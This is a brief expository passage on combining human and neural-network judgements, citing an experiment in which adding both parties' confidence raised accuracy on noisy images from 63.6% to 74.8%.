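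Predictability and independence conflict less than they seem to, because a model's confidence can show users when it is likely to fail, even if it fails on different inputs than they would. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, combining only the labels from a person and a network gave an accuracy of 63.6% on the noisiest images. Adding the confidence of both, and correcting for the mistakes each typically made, raised it to 74.8%. This works in practice only if the model's confidence remains informative on unfamiliar inputs.
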